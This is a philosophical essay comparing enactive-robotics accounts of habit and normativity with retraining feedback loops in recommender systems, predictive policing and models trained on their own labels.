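In a follow-up study, *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* (2022), the light moves around the arena in a circle and pauses once per round. Some robots see it, and others hear it as a tone whose pitch rises as they approach. Forgetting is also more drastic than in the earlier model. A node loses all its influence when its weight reaches zero, and the robot moves at random in states where few active nodes remain.

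The study follows one seeing robot and identifies seven recurring patterns in its behaviour. The robot pursues the light in some patterns and avoids it in others. One pattern formed at about time 250 and did not return until about time 1,250, when the robot performed it a few times. Those performances renewed the pattern's nodes, which then lasted almost to the end of the run. A habit can therefore return after a long lapse if enough of its mechanism remains.

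The researchers picked this run from ten because the robot formed many habits and returned to earlier ones. In some other runs, the robot soon settled into a single behaviour for the rest of the simulation. The example therefore shows that several habits can coexist in one robot, but not that they usually do.

A more systematic study compared 50 seeing robots with 50 hearing robots. All had identical motors and none had a task, but robots with the same sense used their motors more similarly than robots with different senses did. A robot's senses limit which habits can form, and its history then helps determine which of those do.

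The paper's larger claim is that a habit gives a robot a problem of its own. A self-driving car that takes someone to dinner solves the passenger's problem, but a habit persists only if the robot keeps performing it, whether or not that helps anyone. The paper describes this requirement as a norm, and so takes a position on two contested questions, whether it is a norm at all and whose norm it is.

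### A lone habit and a web of habits

In 2014 Egbert and Barandiaran left open whether one habit is enough for agency. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, answer that it is not. A single habit has norms in a basic sense, because some conditions let it continue and others do not. But they write that it "resembles more a parasite than a proper subject". Smoking, for example, sustains itself because each cigarette makes the next one more likely, even though it damages the smoker's lungs.

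Barandiaran and Rama hold that norms in the full sense require parts that depend on one another, as the organs of the body do. The heart's function is to pump blood at a certain rate because the liver, the lungs and the other organs can keep going only if it does, and the heart depends on them in return. A heart that beats too slowly fails by a standard that comes from the organization of the body. Habits can depend on one another in a similar way. For example, a driver's habits of checking the mirror, braking and changing gear fit together, and a lapse in one disrupts the others. When many habits are connected like this, each can help or harm the whole web, and the standard for each is what the web needs to continue. Barandiaran and Rama compare this to closure of constraints, in which processes produce the structures that channel them.

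On this account, an error is a failure of coordination. Its main example is a mistake that the psychologist Jean Piaget described in infants. An infant who has found a toy several times in place A watches someone hide it in place B, but still reaches for A. The reach is a mistake because it no longer fits the infant's goal of getting the toy, even though the movement itself is fine and has worked before.

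The robots do not yet support this part of the theory. Several habits coexist in the 2022 robot, but the paper does not show that any of them needs another to last. It leaves the maintenance of a whole network of habits to future work.

If Barandiaran and Rama are right, a single retraining loop could at most resemble a lone habit, and that would not make it an agent.

### Do norms need a metabolism?

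Some philosophers in this tradition would deny that a robot's habit has even basic norms, because they tie norms to metabolism. For Hans Jonas, whose philosophy of biology influenced the enactive approach, and for Evan Thompson, one of its founders, an organism has something at stake because it must keep exchanging matter with its surroundings to exist. *Enactivism, action and normativity* (Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo, 2015) sets out this family of views before criticizing it. Sugar, for example, has value for a bacterium only because the bacterium needs it to go on producing itself. Self-production therefore provides the most basic norm, which is to keep the organism going and distinct from its surroundings. Survival alone is an all-or-nothing standard, so the enactive philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo added adaptivity, an organism's capacity to detect and counter a drift towards its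 own limits. Cognition can have further norms, but only in a system that already produces itself. A simulated robot does not produce itself, so on a strict reading its habits have no norms.

Smoking is a difficult case for the metabolic view because the habit can grow stronger while it damages the body. The conditions that favour the habit are therefore not those that favour the body. Egbert and Barandiaran note more generally that a habit can benefit or harm the organism that has it. Barandiaran and Rama accordingly distinguish the organization of behaviour from that of the body, although the body supports the organization of behaviour, which in turn helps the body survive.

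That answers the objection better for animals than for robots. The robot's nodes fade because the program subtracts one unit of weight per time unit. If a programmer deleted that term, the robot's paths would need no upkeep, whereas nobody can exempt a cell from decay. The 2022 paper locates the precariousness in the robot's mapping from sensing to movement rather than in its body, but in a simulation, how precarious that mapping is still depends on a setting.

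Egbert and Barandiaran wrote the rule by which nodes fade and recover, but they did not specify the particular habits, such as the rounded square around the light. A pattern can therefore maintain itself under rules that somebody else wrote. Likewise, engineers' choices in setting up retraining do not by themselves rule out a self-sustaining loop.

### Is there a norm at all?

A more radical objection is that self-maintenance involves no norms, even in a living cell. In *The only wrong cell is the dead one*, Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo distinguish norms from dispositions. They imagine a heavy smoker, Manolo, who is disposed to light a cigarette whenever he sees one, much as sugar is disposed to dissolve in water. After his doctor warns him that he is likely to develop a lung disease if he continues, Manolo still has the disposition but resists it, because he is following a norm that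 came from someone else. A bacterium has no one to correct it, so they conclude that it has dispositions but no norms. By the same reasoning, the robot that returned to its swing after the experimenters moved it had only a disposition to return.

The argument behind this comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to add 2, using only numbers below 1,000. When the teacher asks for 1,000 + 2, the pupil answers 1,004 and explains that the rule was to add 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000, and so on. This reading fits every example the pupil has seen. If following a rule meant only acting in line with one's own reading of it, any answer could count as correct, and being right would be no different from seeming right to oneself. Heras-Escribano and colleagues hold that people learn this difference when others correct them, so norms need a community.

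They accept that a person can follow a rule alone. Robinson Crusoe can name the trees on his island and use the names consistently, because he already knows from other people what a mistake is, and because someone else could learn his system. The bacterium has never learned what a mistake is. If it dies, its behaviour was not enough to keep it alive in those surroundings, but they see no reason to call the behaviour incorrect. They add that nobody could separate the cell's own failure from the effect of a hostile environment. If someone switched off the robot's light and its habit faded, one could likewise blame the missing light as easily as the robot.

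The 2015 paper goes further and argues that facts can never ground norms. When we say that a bacterium is searching for food, we are interpreting its behaviour, not reporting another fact about it. If so, no simulation, however detailed, could show that a cell or a habit has norms.

Barandiaran and Rama's account suggests a reply to the Wittgensteinian objection. A heart can beat too slowly even if nobody has a rule about hearts, because the standard is set by what the other organs need, not by the heart itself. In a web of habits, one habit can similarly fail to do what the others require of it, so error is possible without a community. There is much less basis for calling a lone habit mistaken, because no other habits depend on it. The objection is therefore strongest against a single habit, which is the case closest to a single retraining loop.

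Heras-Escribano and colleagues could accept much of this. They allow that a cell's behaviour is directed at goals and can succeed or fail, but they think a norm also requires the agent to be aware that it could be mistaken. They insist that this disagreement is about more than words. Still, both sides agree that some systems continue only if they behave in certain ways. That is enough to make it worth asking whether a retraining loop's own activity creates conditions that the loop must meet to continue, even before deciding whether those conditions count as norms.

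In *The enactive naturalization of normativity*, Mojica raises a different problem from within the enactive approach. If all norms serve self-maintenance, it is unclear how people come to act on norms that are not their own, or acquire habits that make no difference to who they are. Mojica proposes to ground norms in a practical, action-centred conception of meaning that also draws on Wittgenstein. Humming while washing up might be the kind of habit Mojica has in mind. It can sustain itself through repetition even if nothing else in the person's life depends on it, so a habit may sustain itself without serving the web of habits from which Barandiaran and Rama derive norms in the full sense.

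## Is the retraining loop a sensorimotor loop, and whose?

In enactive theory, habits belong to bodies that move and sense. A recommender has no body, but it changes what people see, and the platform records what they do next. If this is enough like moving and sensing, something in a retraining loop could count as a habit. The mapping in the table is inferred from the two literatures and does not seem to appear in either.

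| In an animal or robot | In a retraining loop | On a short-video platform |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | The deployed model's outputs | Rankings on visitors' screens |
| Sensation | Logged behaviour | Seconds watched, likes, purchases |
| How sensation changes with movement | The distribution map | How viewing changes with the ranking |
| Plasticity | Retraining | A new or updated model |

The last row is the weakest. Someone who feels a cup slipping grips it harder at once, without learning anything. In the basic theory of performative prediction, data affect the next outputs only through retraining, so retraining has to stand in for both the quick reaction and the slow learning. Real recommenders can separate the two. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) describes a music recommender at Yandex that takes each listener's history as input, so a skipped song can change the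 next recommendation while the model's weights stay the same. Such a model is already in a closed loop with each listener, and retraining gradually changes how that loop runs.

Researchers who explain perception through the regular ways sensation changes with movement have concentrated on the quick loop between the two. *Learning to perceive in the sensorimotor approach* points out that they have largely neglected how learning alters these patterns, and uses Piaget's theory to explain it.

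### Four kinds of sensorimotor regularity

Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran (2013), in *A Dynamical Systems Account of Sensorimotor Contingencies*, give definitions precise enough to test whether the retraining loop is a sensorimotor loop. They describe an agent and its surroundings with linked equations. The surroundings affect the sensors, the sensors affect the agent's internal state, and the internal state sets the motor commands. The commands move the body, which changes what the sensors pick up. Within this loop they distinguish four kinds of regularity.

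The *sensorimotor environment* is the way sensor readings depend on motor commands when the commands are cut off from the internal state and allowed to vary freely. When someone holds a sponge between thumb and forefinger, a tighter grip brings more pressure, and the pressure vanishes once the fingers are further apart than the sponge is wide. These facts depend on the hand and the sponge, whatever the person is doing.

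The distribution map is the same kind of object. It gives the data that would result from deploying any model, regardless of who chose it or why. In the watch-time example, the average outcome is 12 + 0.4f, where f is the prediction. The slope, 0.4, corresponds to Buhrmann and colleagues' derivative of sensation with respect to movement. The sensitivity ε in the convergence theorem is an upper limit on such slopes. The map also depends on the platform's equivalent of a body. A platform that logs clicks gets different data from the same people than one that logs seconds watched, much as robots with different senses formed different habits in *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box*.

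The *sensorimotor habitat* is the set of paths the system follows once the link is restored. Suppose the person squeezes the sponge until it resists by a certain amount, relaxes until the pressure falls to a certain level, and squeezes again. Nobody could deduce this rhythm from the hand and the sponge alone. Buhrmann and colleagues compare the sensorimotor environment to a room, whose walls limit what a person can do in it but do not determine whether the person meditates, lies down or exercises.

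Retraining loops have a habitat too, and most of the theory of performative prediction is about it. The same distribution map can produce quite different habitats under different retraining rules. For example, adding a penalty can make predictions converge when they would otherwise grow without limit, and fitting the model to all past data can make it converge when it would otherwise alternate forever.

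A reliable pattern within the habitat is a *sensorimotor coordination* if it contributes to a goal. For a person who wants to tell soft sponges from hard ones, the squeezing rhythm is a coordination, because how far the fingers travel before turning back depends on how soft the sponge is. Stroking the surface lightly would not help. Buhrmann and colleagues also discuss a malfunctioning guided missile. It may still fly a stable path, but the path is a coordination only if it helps the missile track its target.

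A stable point can therefore be a coordination only relative to some goal. If the goal is to predict watch time accurately, settling at 20 seconds qualifies. But retraining can also settle into something like the broken missile's path, as in the coin example, where every model converges to the forecast with the highest error.

A *sensorimotor strategy* organizes several coordinations in a way that the agent uses regularly because it has proved better by some standard, such as speed or accuracy. A worker who sorts thousands of sponges a day might squeeze each one once, while a more cautious tester would squeeze it several times. Buhrmann and colleagues leave open where such standards come from, so that their definitions can work with norms derived from control theory, evolution or enactive ideas about agency.

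Engineers at platforms select among whole arrangements by a standard. At Yandex, for example, Lipkina and colleagues tested a new recommender that scores each song on several tasks and combines the scores with fixed weights. In a live experiment, it increased the number of active users by 1.41% compared with the existing system, a chain of more than 15 candidate generators followed by two stages of ranking. A single retraining loop refits a model within one arrangement without comparing that arrangement with others, so it has no strategy of its own, though the company that runs it may have many.

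Under the definitions of Buhrmann and colleagues, a pattern can be a coordination even if somebody else set the goal, so the outside origin of the retraining loop's goal shouldn't be given too much weight. They illustrate their definitions with a simulated agent that approaches narrow shapes and moves away from wide ones. They chose this task themselves and used artificial evolution to find a neural network that could do it.

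### Monolith, a loop that closes in minutes

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has described a recommender in enough detail to trace the retraining loop through its components. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) explain in *Monolith* that such models have two kinds of parameters. Most are in embedding tables, which hold a list of numbers for each user and each item. The rest are the weights of a neural network that all users share.

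When a request arrives, the serving machines look up the relevant table entries, run the network and return a ranking. The user's clicks and likes go into one queue, and the features that describe the request go into another. A program matches the two and keeps unmatched features on disk, since a user may take days to buy something. Training machines learn from the matched examples as they arrive and adjust their own copy of the parameters. About once a minute, Monolith sends the table entries that have changed to the serving machines. It sends the shared weights only once a day because they change more slowly. If 100,000 entries change in a minute, the update is about 400 megabytes, whereas a whole model is usually several terabytes.

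Liu and colleagues tested the benefit of this speed on a public record of seven days of advertising clicks. They trained models on the first five days and let some of them keep learning during the last two. They measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen clicked advertisement above a randomly chosen unclicked one. AUC was about 79.4% for models that stopped learning after the fifth day, 79.66% with updates every five hours, 79.78% with hourly updates, and 79.80% with updates every 30 minutes. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, online training improved AUC by 14% to 18% on each of seven days.

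These gains are not evidence of feedback. The clicks in the public record had already happened, so no prediction could change them, and the models that kept learning did better because they kept up with a changing world. Liu and colleagues say they built the system to keep up with people's interests, which can shift from one minute to the next. In the live test, the model's scores could affect which advertisements people saw, but the result does not show how much of the gain came from following people's behaviour and how much, if any, came from steering it.

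Monolith also deletes a table entry if its user or item stays inactive for a set period, which engineers can adjust for each table. These entries are the part of an industrial recommender most like the nodes in the robot habit model, which fade unless the robot returns to them. A video's entry helps determine how prominently the platform shows it, and prominence brings views, which keep the entry from expiring.

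The resemblance between the model's entries and the robot's nodes is only partial. Links from friends could keep a video's entry active without any help from the ranking. More importantly, the robot may start to move differently when a node fades, whereas an entry usually expires after whatever pattern it supported has ended. Liu and colleagues delete old entries to save memory, because the model hardly ever uses them.

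Several large platforms now close the loop about as quickly. Yandex updates its music recommender every ten minutes, on events that are usually less than an hour old. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that trains continually and sends its new parameters to the serving machines in real time. *TAGR* (2026) describes a similar loop for advertising in Kuaishou's live streams. In *PIT* (2026), from the same company, training also changes the codes that identify items, and the serving machines receive the new codes with the new parameters. *RecoGEM* (2026) reports frequent online updates in a system that serves an average of 400 million users a day.

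### Where the mapping strains

A deployed model's weights stay fixed until the next update, while an animal's nervous system changes as the animal acts. This difference is large when engineers retrain a model once a month, but much smaller when they update it every minute. A simulated robot's controller also changes in small discrete steps. This argument applies to only part of Monolith, though, because its shared weights still reach users only once a day.

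Speed by itself does not make a loop more like a habit either. Suppose the watch-time platform updates every minute, and each update moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards the latest average viewing time. A prediction that starts at 5 seconds comes within 0.4 seconds of the stable point, 20 seconds, in an hour. Fast online learning gets a contracting loop to its stable point sooner, but the influence of the starting model still fades.

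Pooling is a harder objection to answer. A habit coordinates one body with its surroundings, whereas a recommender learns from the combined behaviour of millions of people, and one person's viewing changes what others see. Suppose half the viewers of a video have a stable signal of 16 seconds and the other half 8, the feedback strength is 0.4 for everyone, and the model can't tell the two groups apart. The prediction settles at 20 seconds, which is right on average but wrong for every viewer, since the first group watches for 24 seconds and the second for 16. Monolith's user entries reduce the problem because each is trained on one person's behaviour, but its item entries and shared weights still combine everyone's.

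The logs also contain responses only to what the platform showed. This is a statistical defect, and it damaged the models at Pinterest, but it strengthens the comparison with habit. An animal also feels only the results of movements it makes, and the robots in the habit model create new nodes only in states they have visited.

Platforms work around this limit, which strains the mapping. During training, the Yandex model generates its own lists of candidate songs, and a larger model, which never serves listeners directly, scores them. These lists supply more than 90% of the distinct songs that the larger model scores, although training gives equal weight to the songs that listeners were offered. Xue and colleagues likewise add scores from a reward system, because data on displayed advertisements alone are too limited. The equivalent for the robot would be someone repeatedly adding nodes along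 paths it had never taken. The scores still carry some of the feedback, but only indirectly, because the larger model at Yandex learned from listeners' histories.

### What would the unit be?

Buhrmann and colleagues allow researchers to draw the line between agent and environment differently for different purposes, provided they then keep to it. This freedom causes no problem when researchers only want to describe how a loop behaves. But anyone who claims that something sustains *itself* has to specify what that thing is.

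The model is probably the worst candidate for the loop's owner, though it is the obvious one. Monolith keeps one copy of the parameters for training and another for serving, and the two are rarely identical. Neither copy does anything until a machine runs it. Models are also easy to replace. *RecoGEM* supported more than ten model families in nine months of operation.

The pipeline that logs data, trains models and serves them outlasts any one model, but unlike a cell, it does not make its own replacement parts. Monolith relies on a daily backup. Liu and colleagues estimate that, with 1,000 machines storing the parameters, one will fail about every ten days and lose a day's updates for some 15,000 of 15 million users. The failed machine's parameters can be restored because engineers set up the backup, and the pipeline would work the same way whatever the model had learned.

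One could widen the unit to include both the platform and its users. This larger unit contains everything that closes the loop, and it may well sustain itself. Kuaishou's new model raised advertising revenue by up to 4.2% in live tests, and such revenue helps pay for the servers that run the model. But businesses could sustain themselves before model retraining existed, so this would not show that a stable point sustains itself. Users also fit awkwardly into such a unit, since they have lives outside it and may use several competing platforms.

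Egbert and Barandiaran define a habit as including only part of the robot and part of its surroundings, which suggests a smaller unit that cuts across all of these. In a retraining loop, that unit would be a particular pattern, such as the prominence of one video. The pattern includes the video's table entry, its rank and the viewing that its rank attracts. The entry helps to maintain the rank, the rank helps to maintain the viewing, and the viewing helps to maintain the entry.

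This suggests that a process belongs to the unit if the pattern depends on it and it also depends on the pattern. Electricity and the training schedule do not depend on the pattern, because both would carry on if the video disappeared. They are conditions the pattern needs, not parts of it. Habits have such conditions too. The habit of looking right at the kerb needs a beating heart and a brain that can learn, but it does not keep the brain able to learn. So the fact that engineers run the training does not by itself disqualify the pattern, any more than dependence on a brain disqualifies a habit.

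The drawback of this answer is that the unit no longer matches anything the engineers built or could easily point to. The unit also causes only part of the viewing it includes, since people would watch the video for some of that time even if the prediction were zero.

### What the case against language-model agency leaves standing

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) use enactive theory to ask whether AI systems could be agents, though they consider language models rather than recommenders. They set three conditions. First, an agent must produce or at least sustain itself as something distinct from its surroundings. Second, it must have norms of its own, which come from what it needs to continue. Third, it must regulate its exchanges with its surroundings by those norms, so that it is the source of its actions. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three. Its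 metabolism builds its parts and its membrane, which makes sugar good for it and some other chemicals bad, and it moves accordingly.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model such as ChatGPT fails the first two conditions and, in part, the third. Once training ends, use leaves no trace in the model, and people have to build and maintain it. It is hard to say what the agent would be, since the candidates include the text being processed, the fixed operations that transform it and the hardware underneath. The model is not at risk of running down, and its loss function comes entirely from outside. It also waits for a prompt, although they accept that software which feeds a model's outputs back to it partly meets the third condition. The argument concerns how these systems are organized, so the large gains in their abilities since 2024 do not refute it.

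Learning after deployment removes one of these premises, because use now changes the model's parameters. A ranking by Monolith changes what users do, and within minutes their behaviour changes the parameters behind later rankings. The same can happen with a language model, as in the five-hour training cycle of the coding assistant Cursor.

The other premises mostly hold. A system can be affected by its own activity without being produced by it, and people still build and maintain the servers. Engineers still choose the loss function that each retraining run applies. A recommender still runs only when it receives a request, although its earlier rankings may influence whether the user returns to make one. It also becomes harder to say what the agent would be, because the logs and the users are now candidates too.

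The remaining argument is against agency, and Barandiaran and Rama deny that a habit on its own is an agent. A pattern in the loop could therefore resemble a habit even if self-maintenance were the only one of these conditions for agency that it met. Barandiaran and Almendros also do not rule out future kinds of digital agents.

A related argument from enactive linguistics treats language as something people do together, which no collection of text can fully capture. In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) argue that language models lack a living body, participation in shared activity, and precarity (having something at stake). They point out that a model learns from a fixed body of text and doesn't add to it while learning. People learning a language take part in the conversations they learn from.

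The claim about fixed data doesn't hold for a model that keeps learning, because what a recommender shows today helps produce the data it is later trained on. But Birhane and McGann mean more by participation than adding to the data. People in a conversation complete one another's sentences and notice and repair misunderstandings, and a log of watch times involves none of this. Continued learning also doesn't give the model a living body or anything to lose.

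Birhane and McGann's main example of what language models lack happens to involve a feedback loop. On some social media platforms, automated filters look for sensitive words, so users write "unalive" for "dead" and "leg booty" for "LGBT+". The filter has changed the language it was built to screen. If the platform retrained it on the new words, users would have a reason to invent others, much as drivers abandon a road once a traffic forecast has filled it with cars. Birhane and McGann stress that people go to this trouble because the conversations matter to them. If users gave up on those conversations, the filter would keep running but would have less to remove.

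## If a loop's pattern were erased, would it come back?

Suppose engineers delete everything a platform's model has learned about one video, along with the viewing records behind it. They then continue retraining with the same video, audience and training rule. If the video becomes as prominent as before, those three things were enough to produce its prominence. If it doesn't, the prominence existed only because of what had happened before the erasure. This test is an inference from the enactive idea that a habit depends on its own past performance, and nobody in either field seems to have proposed it.

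Switching off the feedback is a different intervention from erasing the pattern. The platform could do it by showing every video equally prominently, whatever the model predicts. "Self-sustaining" can mean that a pattern collapses when the feedback stops or that it exists only because it existed before, and these two senses are easy to confuse.

### Needing feedback and needing a past

Suppose the stable signal s in Hardt's watch-time model is 1 second and the feedback strength b is 0.9. Predictions settle at 10 seconds, because 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If the feedback were switched off, people would watch for only 1 second, so nine-tenths of the pattern depends on the feedback continuing. But if the engineers reset the prediction to 0 and leave the feedback on, it climbs back toward 10, because s and b alone determine where it settles. The next models predict 1, 1.9, 2.71 and 3.44, and the prediction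 passes 5 in the seventh round and 9.9 in the forty-fourth.

Now let s be 0 and b be 1, a case outside Hardt's theory, which assumes that the stable signal is not zero. People then watch for exactly as long as the model predicts. If the model predicts 10 seconds, people watch for 10 seconds, and the retrained model predicts 10 again. A prediction of 3 would also have lasted. The prediction is 10 only because an earlier model predicted 10, and if the engineers reset it to 0, it stays at 0.

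| Intervention at a level of 10 | s = 1, b = 0.9 | s = 0, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback off for good | falls to 1 | falls to 0 |
| Feedback off for one round, then on again | returns to 10 | stays at 0 |
| Prediction reset to 0, feedback left on | returns to 10 | stays at 0 |

Both patterns need feedback, but only the second needs its own past. (Initials carved in a stone are the reverse case: they depend on the past and need no feedback at all.)

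But the second loop is a poor model of a habit. It holds its level only if b is exactly 1. At 0.99 the level halves about every 69 rounds, and at 1.01 it doubles about every 70. Even with b at 1, a tiny positive stable signal makes the predictions climb forever. And if a faulty update lowers the prediction from 10 to 9, it stays at 9. By contrast, the simulated robot that Egbert and Barandiaran trained to swing in front of a light went back to its swing after they moved it.

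A loop can combine memory with recovery if people's response is uneven. Suppose a platform gives a video no promotion when its predicted watch time is below 4 seconds, full promotion when it is above 6, and partial promotion in between. People watch for 2 seconds without promotion and 8 with full promotion, and watch time rises in a straight line from 2 to 8 as the prediction goes from 4 to 6. Retraining then leaves a prediction of 2 or 8 unchanged. If a faulty update lowers the 8 to 6.1, the next model predicts 8 again. If it lowers the 8 to 4.5, people watch for 3.5 seconds, so the next model predicts 3.5 and the one after that predicts 2. A prediction reset to 0 also ends up at 2 and never returns to 8.

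This is much closer to the trained robots, which ended up near the light or far from it depending on their training. If someone replaced a robot's nodes with random ones, the robot might well develop some other habit, as the untrained robots did.

The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues rules out loops like this one, because under its conditions there is only one stable point. The invented platform violates those conditions for predictions between 4 and 6 seconds, where each second added to the prediction adds three seconds of viewing. So in the basic theory, where the population has no memory, a loop's past can have a lasting effect only if the feedback is strong for at least some predictions.

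### Does coming back rule out self-maintenance?

One could object that many self-maintaining things come back after being erased. The spinning water in a whirlpool over a bathtub drain holds the funnel open, and the whirlpool forms again if someone stirs it away. Similarly, a Londoner who lost the habit of looking right before crossing the road after a head injury would probably acquire it again, because the traffic still comes from the right. Its return wouldn't show that it had never been a habit.

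I think the objection is right as far as it goes, since nine of the ten seconds in the first loop exist only because the loop is running. But whether a pattern would come back after being erased affects what explains it. Anyone who knows s and b can calculate the 10 seconds without knowing the loop's history, while nobody could work out where a trained robot will go from its equations and its light alone. Similarly, the traffic explains why people in London look right, but a particular person does so without thinking because of practice.

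If the pattern fails to return with everything else unchanged, it must therefore have depended on its past. But a pattern that does return may still maintain itself from moment to moment, and we need other evidence to judge whether that makes it anything like a habit.

### Patrols that follow crime records

Small details can determine whether a loop's pattern would come back after being erased. The clearest demonstration comes from predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to decide where police should patrol. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) model this as an urn. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in neighbourhood A and black balls for those in neighbourhood B. Each day an officer draws a ball, patrols the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back, along with another of the same colour if the officer discovers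 a crime. Nobody records what happened in the other neighbourhood that day.

Suppose crime is equally common in both neighbourhoods. The share of red balls always settles at a value determined by chance. This final share follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one of each, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with 609 red and 379 black, the share ends up near 62%, typically within one or two percentage points. Two identical neighbourhoods can therefore permanently receive very different amounts of policing. Emptying the urn, putting back one ball of each colour and starting again would produce a new random split.

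This urn is the loop with s = 0 and b = 1 plus random variation, because on average the new records have the same proportions as the old ones. Each new ball also tends to change the share less as the urn fills. An early ball can move the share by many percentage points, but the thousandth moves it by at most a tenth of a point.

Ensign and colleagues prove that if officers instead discover a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B ends up with all the patrols, with probability 1, from any start that includes both colours. Of the two loops, only this runaway one would regain its pattern after an erasure.

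The pattern would return very slowly, however. The model's average growth implies that if each neighbourhood starts with 100 records, A's share takes about 38 years of daily patrols to fall from 50% to 45%. If A starts with 100 records and B with 10, B needs roughly a trillion records to catch up. A loop whose long-run state provably doesn't depend on its early records can still stay where those records put it for as long as it is in use. Anyone who ran an erasure test on a real system would have to decide how long to wait, since a very slow return would be practically the same as none.

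Ensign and colleagues also simulated two districts of Oakland, California, giving each ball in the urn a 1% chance of disappearing each round. One district began with 609 records and had an estimated 3.69 drug crimes a day, while the other had 379 records and 2.82 crimes. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7% of officers to the first district. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn model moved towards sending all of them there. But that district had both the longer record and the higher crime rate, so we can't tell from the simulation which caused the shift. Repeating it with the starting records swapped would have separated the two effects.

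Residents' crime reports do not depend on where the police are, so they provide a stable signal. If these reports carry half the weight, the Oakland urn settles at about 60% from any starting point, which is wrong by only a few points. Ensign and colleagues also propose a filter. If police spend 90% of their days in A, the software discards 90% of the crimes they discover there and only 10% of those they discover in B. The urn then settles at the true proportions whatever it started with. When the two crime rates are equal, the loop keeps the effects of its past permanently unless this filter is added, and the filter changes only which records the engineers keep.

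They tested the filter on a simulation of PredPol, a commercial system that learned at each step from the previous 180 days of incidents. Without the filter, the share of patrols varied widely across 300 one-year runs. With it, the share stayed around the correct figure but was still very noisy. The runs could differ after a year because early events have a lasting effect or because the system settles slowly and noisily, so this result is weaker evidence of memory than the urn theorem.

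### Recommenders and interests that change

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) tested something close to the other intervention, switching the feedback off. They simulated 100 users, each of whom picked one item per step according to personal taste and the item's rank. Ten new items arrived at every step. In one condition, the recommender trained once, after 50 steps, and the simulation ran for 50 more. In the other, it trained after 10 steps and then again at each of the remaining 90.

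They paired each user with the most similar other user, measured how much their choices overlapped, and compared that with the overlap under ideal recommendations. After a single training, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back to it. With repeated training, the overlap rose above that level and kept growing for every recommender except one that ranked items at random.

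The extra similarity therefore seems to need continued retraining. But part of the fading may have occurred because the suggestions of a recommender that trained only once became outdated. It could recommend only items that existed when it trained, and users could pick each item only once.

Chaney and colleagues did not clear the records partway through, so they did not test erasure. If they had, whether the pattern came back might have depended on how one describes it. Users would presumably grow too similar again after their records were wiped, because the same recommender would be at work on the same tastes, but they might converge on different items. The published results are averages over ten simulated worlds, and they would look the same whether users converged on the same kind of item in all ten or on a different kind in each. Similarly, in the urn with equal crime rates, some division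 of patrols always forms, but a different one would form after an erasure.

Users' tastes never changed in that simulation. They do change in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019), so part of the pattern is in the users rather than the model. The simulated user has a numerical interest in each item. An interest of 0 means a 50% chance of clicking when the item appears, and higher interest means a higher chance. A click shifts the interest by a small fixed step, and if the item is shown but not clicked, the interest shifts by the same amount in the opposite direction. The steps differ between items and are at most 0.01 in size.

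When clicks strengthen interest, an interest above 0 tends to grow, because the user clicks more often than not, and an interest below 0 tends to fall. With a step of 0.01, an interest that starts at 0.5 almost always grows. One that starts at 0.05 grows in about 70% of runs, and the first couple of hundred showings largely determine whether it grows or falls.

Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders over 5,000 steps, with 30 runs each. Interests became extreme fastest under a recommender that had information on which items would hook the user most quickly. They changed more slowly under two standard algorithms that learn by trial and error, and slowest under random recommendations, which still pushed interests to extremes eventually. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a recommender can only speed up or slow down this process, and that the process itself depends on how people's interests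 respond to exposure.

If that is right, engineers who deleted the model and its logs would erase very little of the pattern. The new model would start with a user who already loved some items and disliked others, so it would soon learn to serve the same things as before. To erase the pattern, the engineers would also have to reset the user's interests, and an interest that restarted near 0 could then go the other way. The pattern therefore depends on the past through the user's interests, which the basic theory of performative prediction does not account for. This dependence follows from Jiang and colleagues' assumption that exposure reinforces interest without limit, and they note that studies of online news and politics disagree about whether anything like this happens.

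### Models that learn from their own labels

Training data can also preserve a loop's past. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies models that learn partly from labels produced by earlier models. For example, people might post photographs with automatic tags, and a company might later collect them for training. Old data stay in the training set, and each round adds m new examples with human labels and k with labels from the latest model.

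Whether such a loop amplifies a bias depends largely on how the model handles uncertain cases. In one of Taori and Hashimoto's examples, a set of photographs shows women who could be either nurses or doctors, and two-thirds of the labels are "nurse". A model that always picks the likelier label tags every new photograph "nurse", which raises the proportion of "nurse" labels in the next data set. A model that tags a random two-thirds of them "nurse" keeps the proportion the same. Taori and Hashimoto prove that if a trained model's bias never differs from its training data's by more than δ, the loop never moves the bias more than δ(m + k)/m from the original human level, where m and k are the numbers of new labels from humans and models. That limit is 5δ when models supply 80% of the new labels and 2δ when they supply half.

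Their experiments support this where training is faithful to its data. In an image set in which half the pictures were dogs, the share of "dog" predictions rose by just 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds with 80% model labels, and by 0.3 points with 50%. In a set of pictures of everyday activities, the first model already predicted female 90% of the time for activities where about 70% of the human labels were female. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% with 80% model labels and 95% with 50%.

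They found a similar contrast with text when they fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early language model, to complete sentences. When the model picked each word at random from among the likelier ones, the average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 in 13 rounds. With beam search, which looks for the single likeliest completion, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than their formula allowed. Training the beam-search model for five times as long, so that it nearly memorized its data, reduced the final figure to 0.8. GPT-2 was already old in 2022, and these numbers are weak evidence about current models, but the argument about copying and amplifying does not depend on the model's size.

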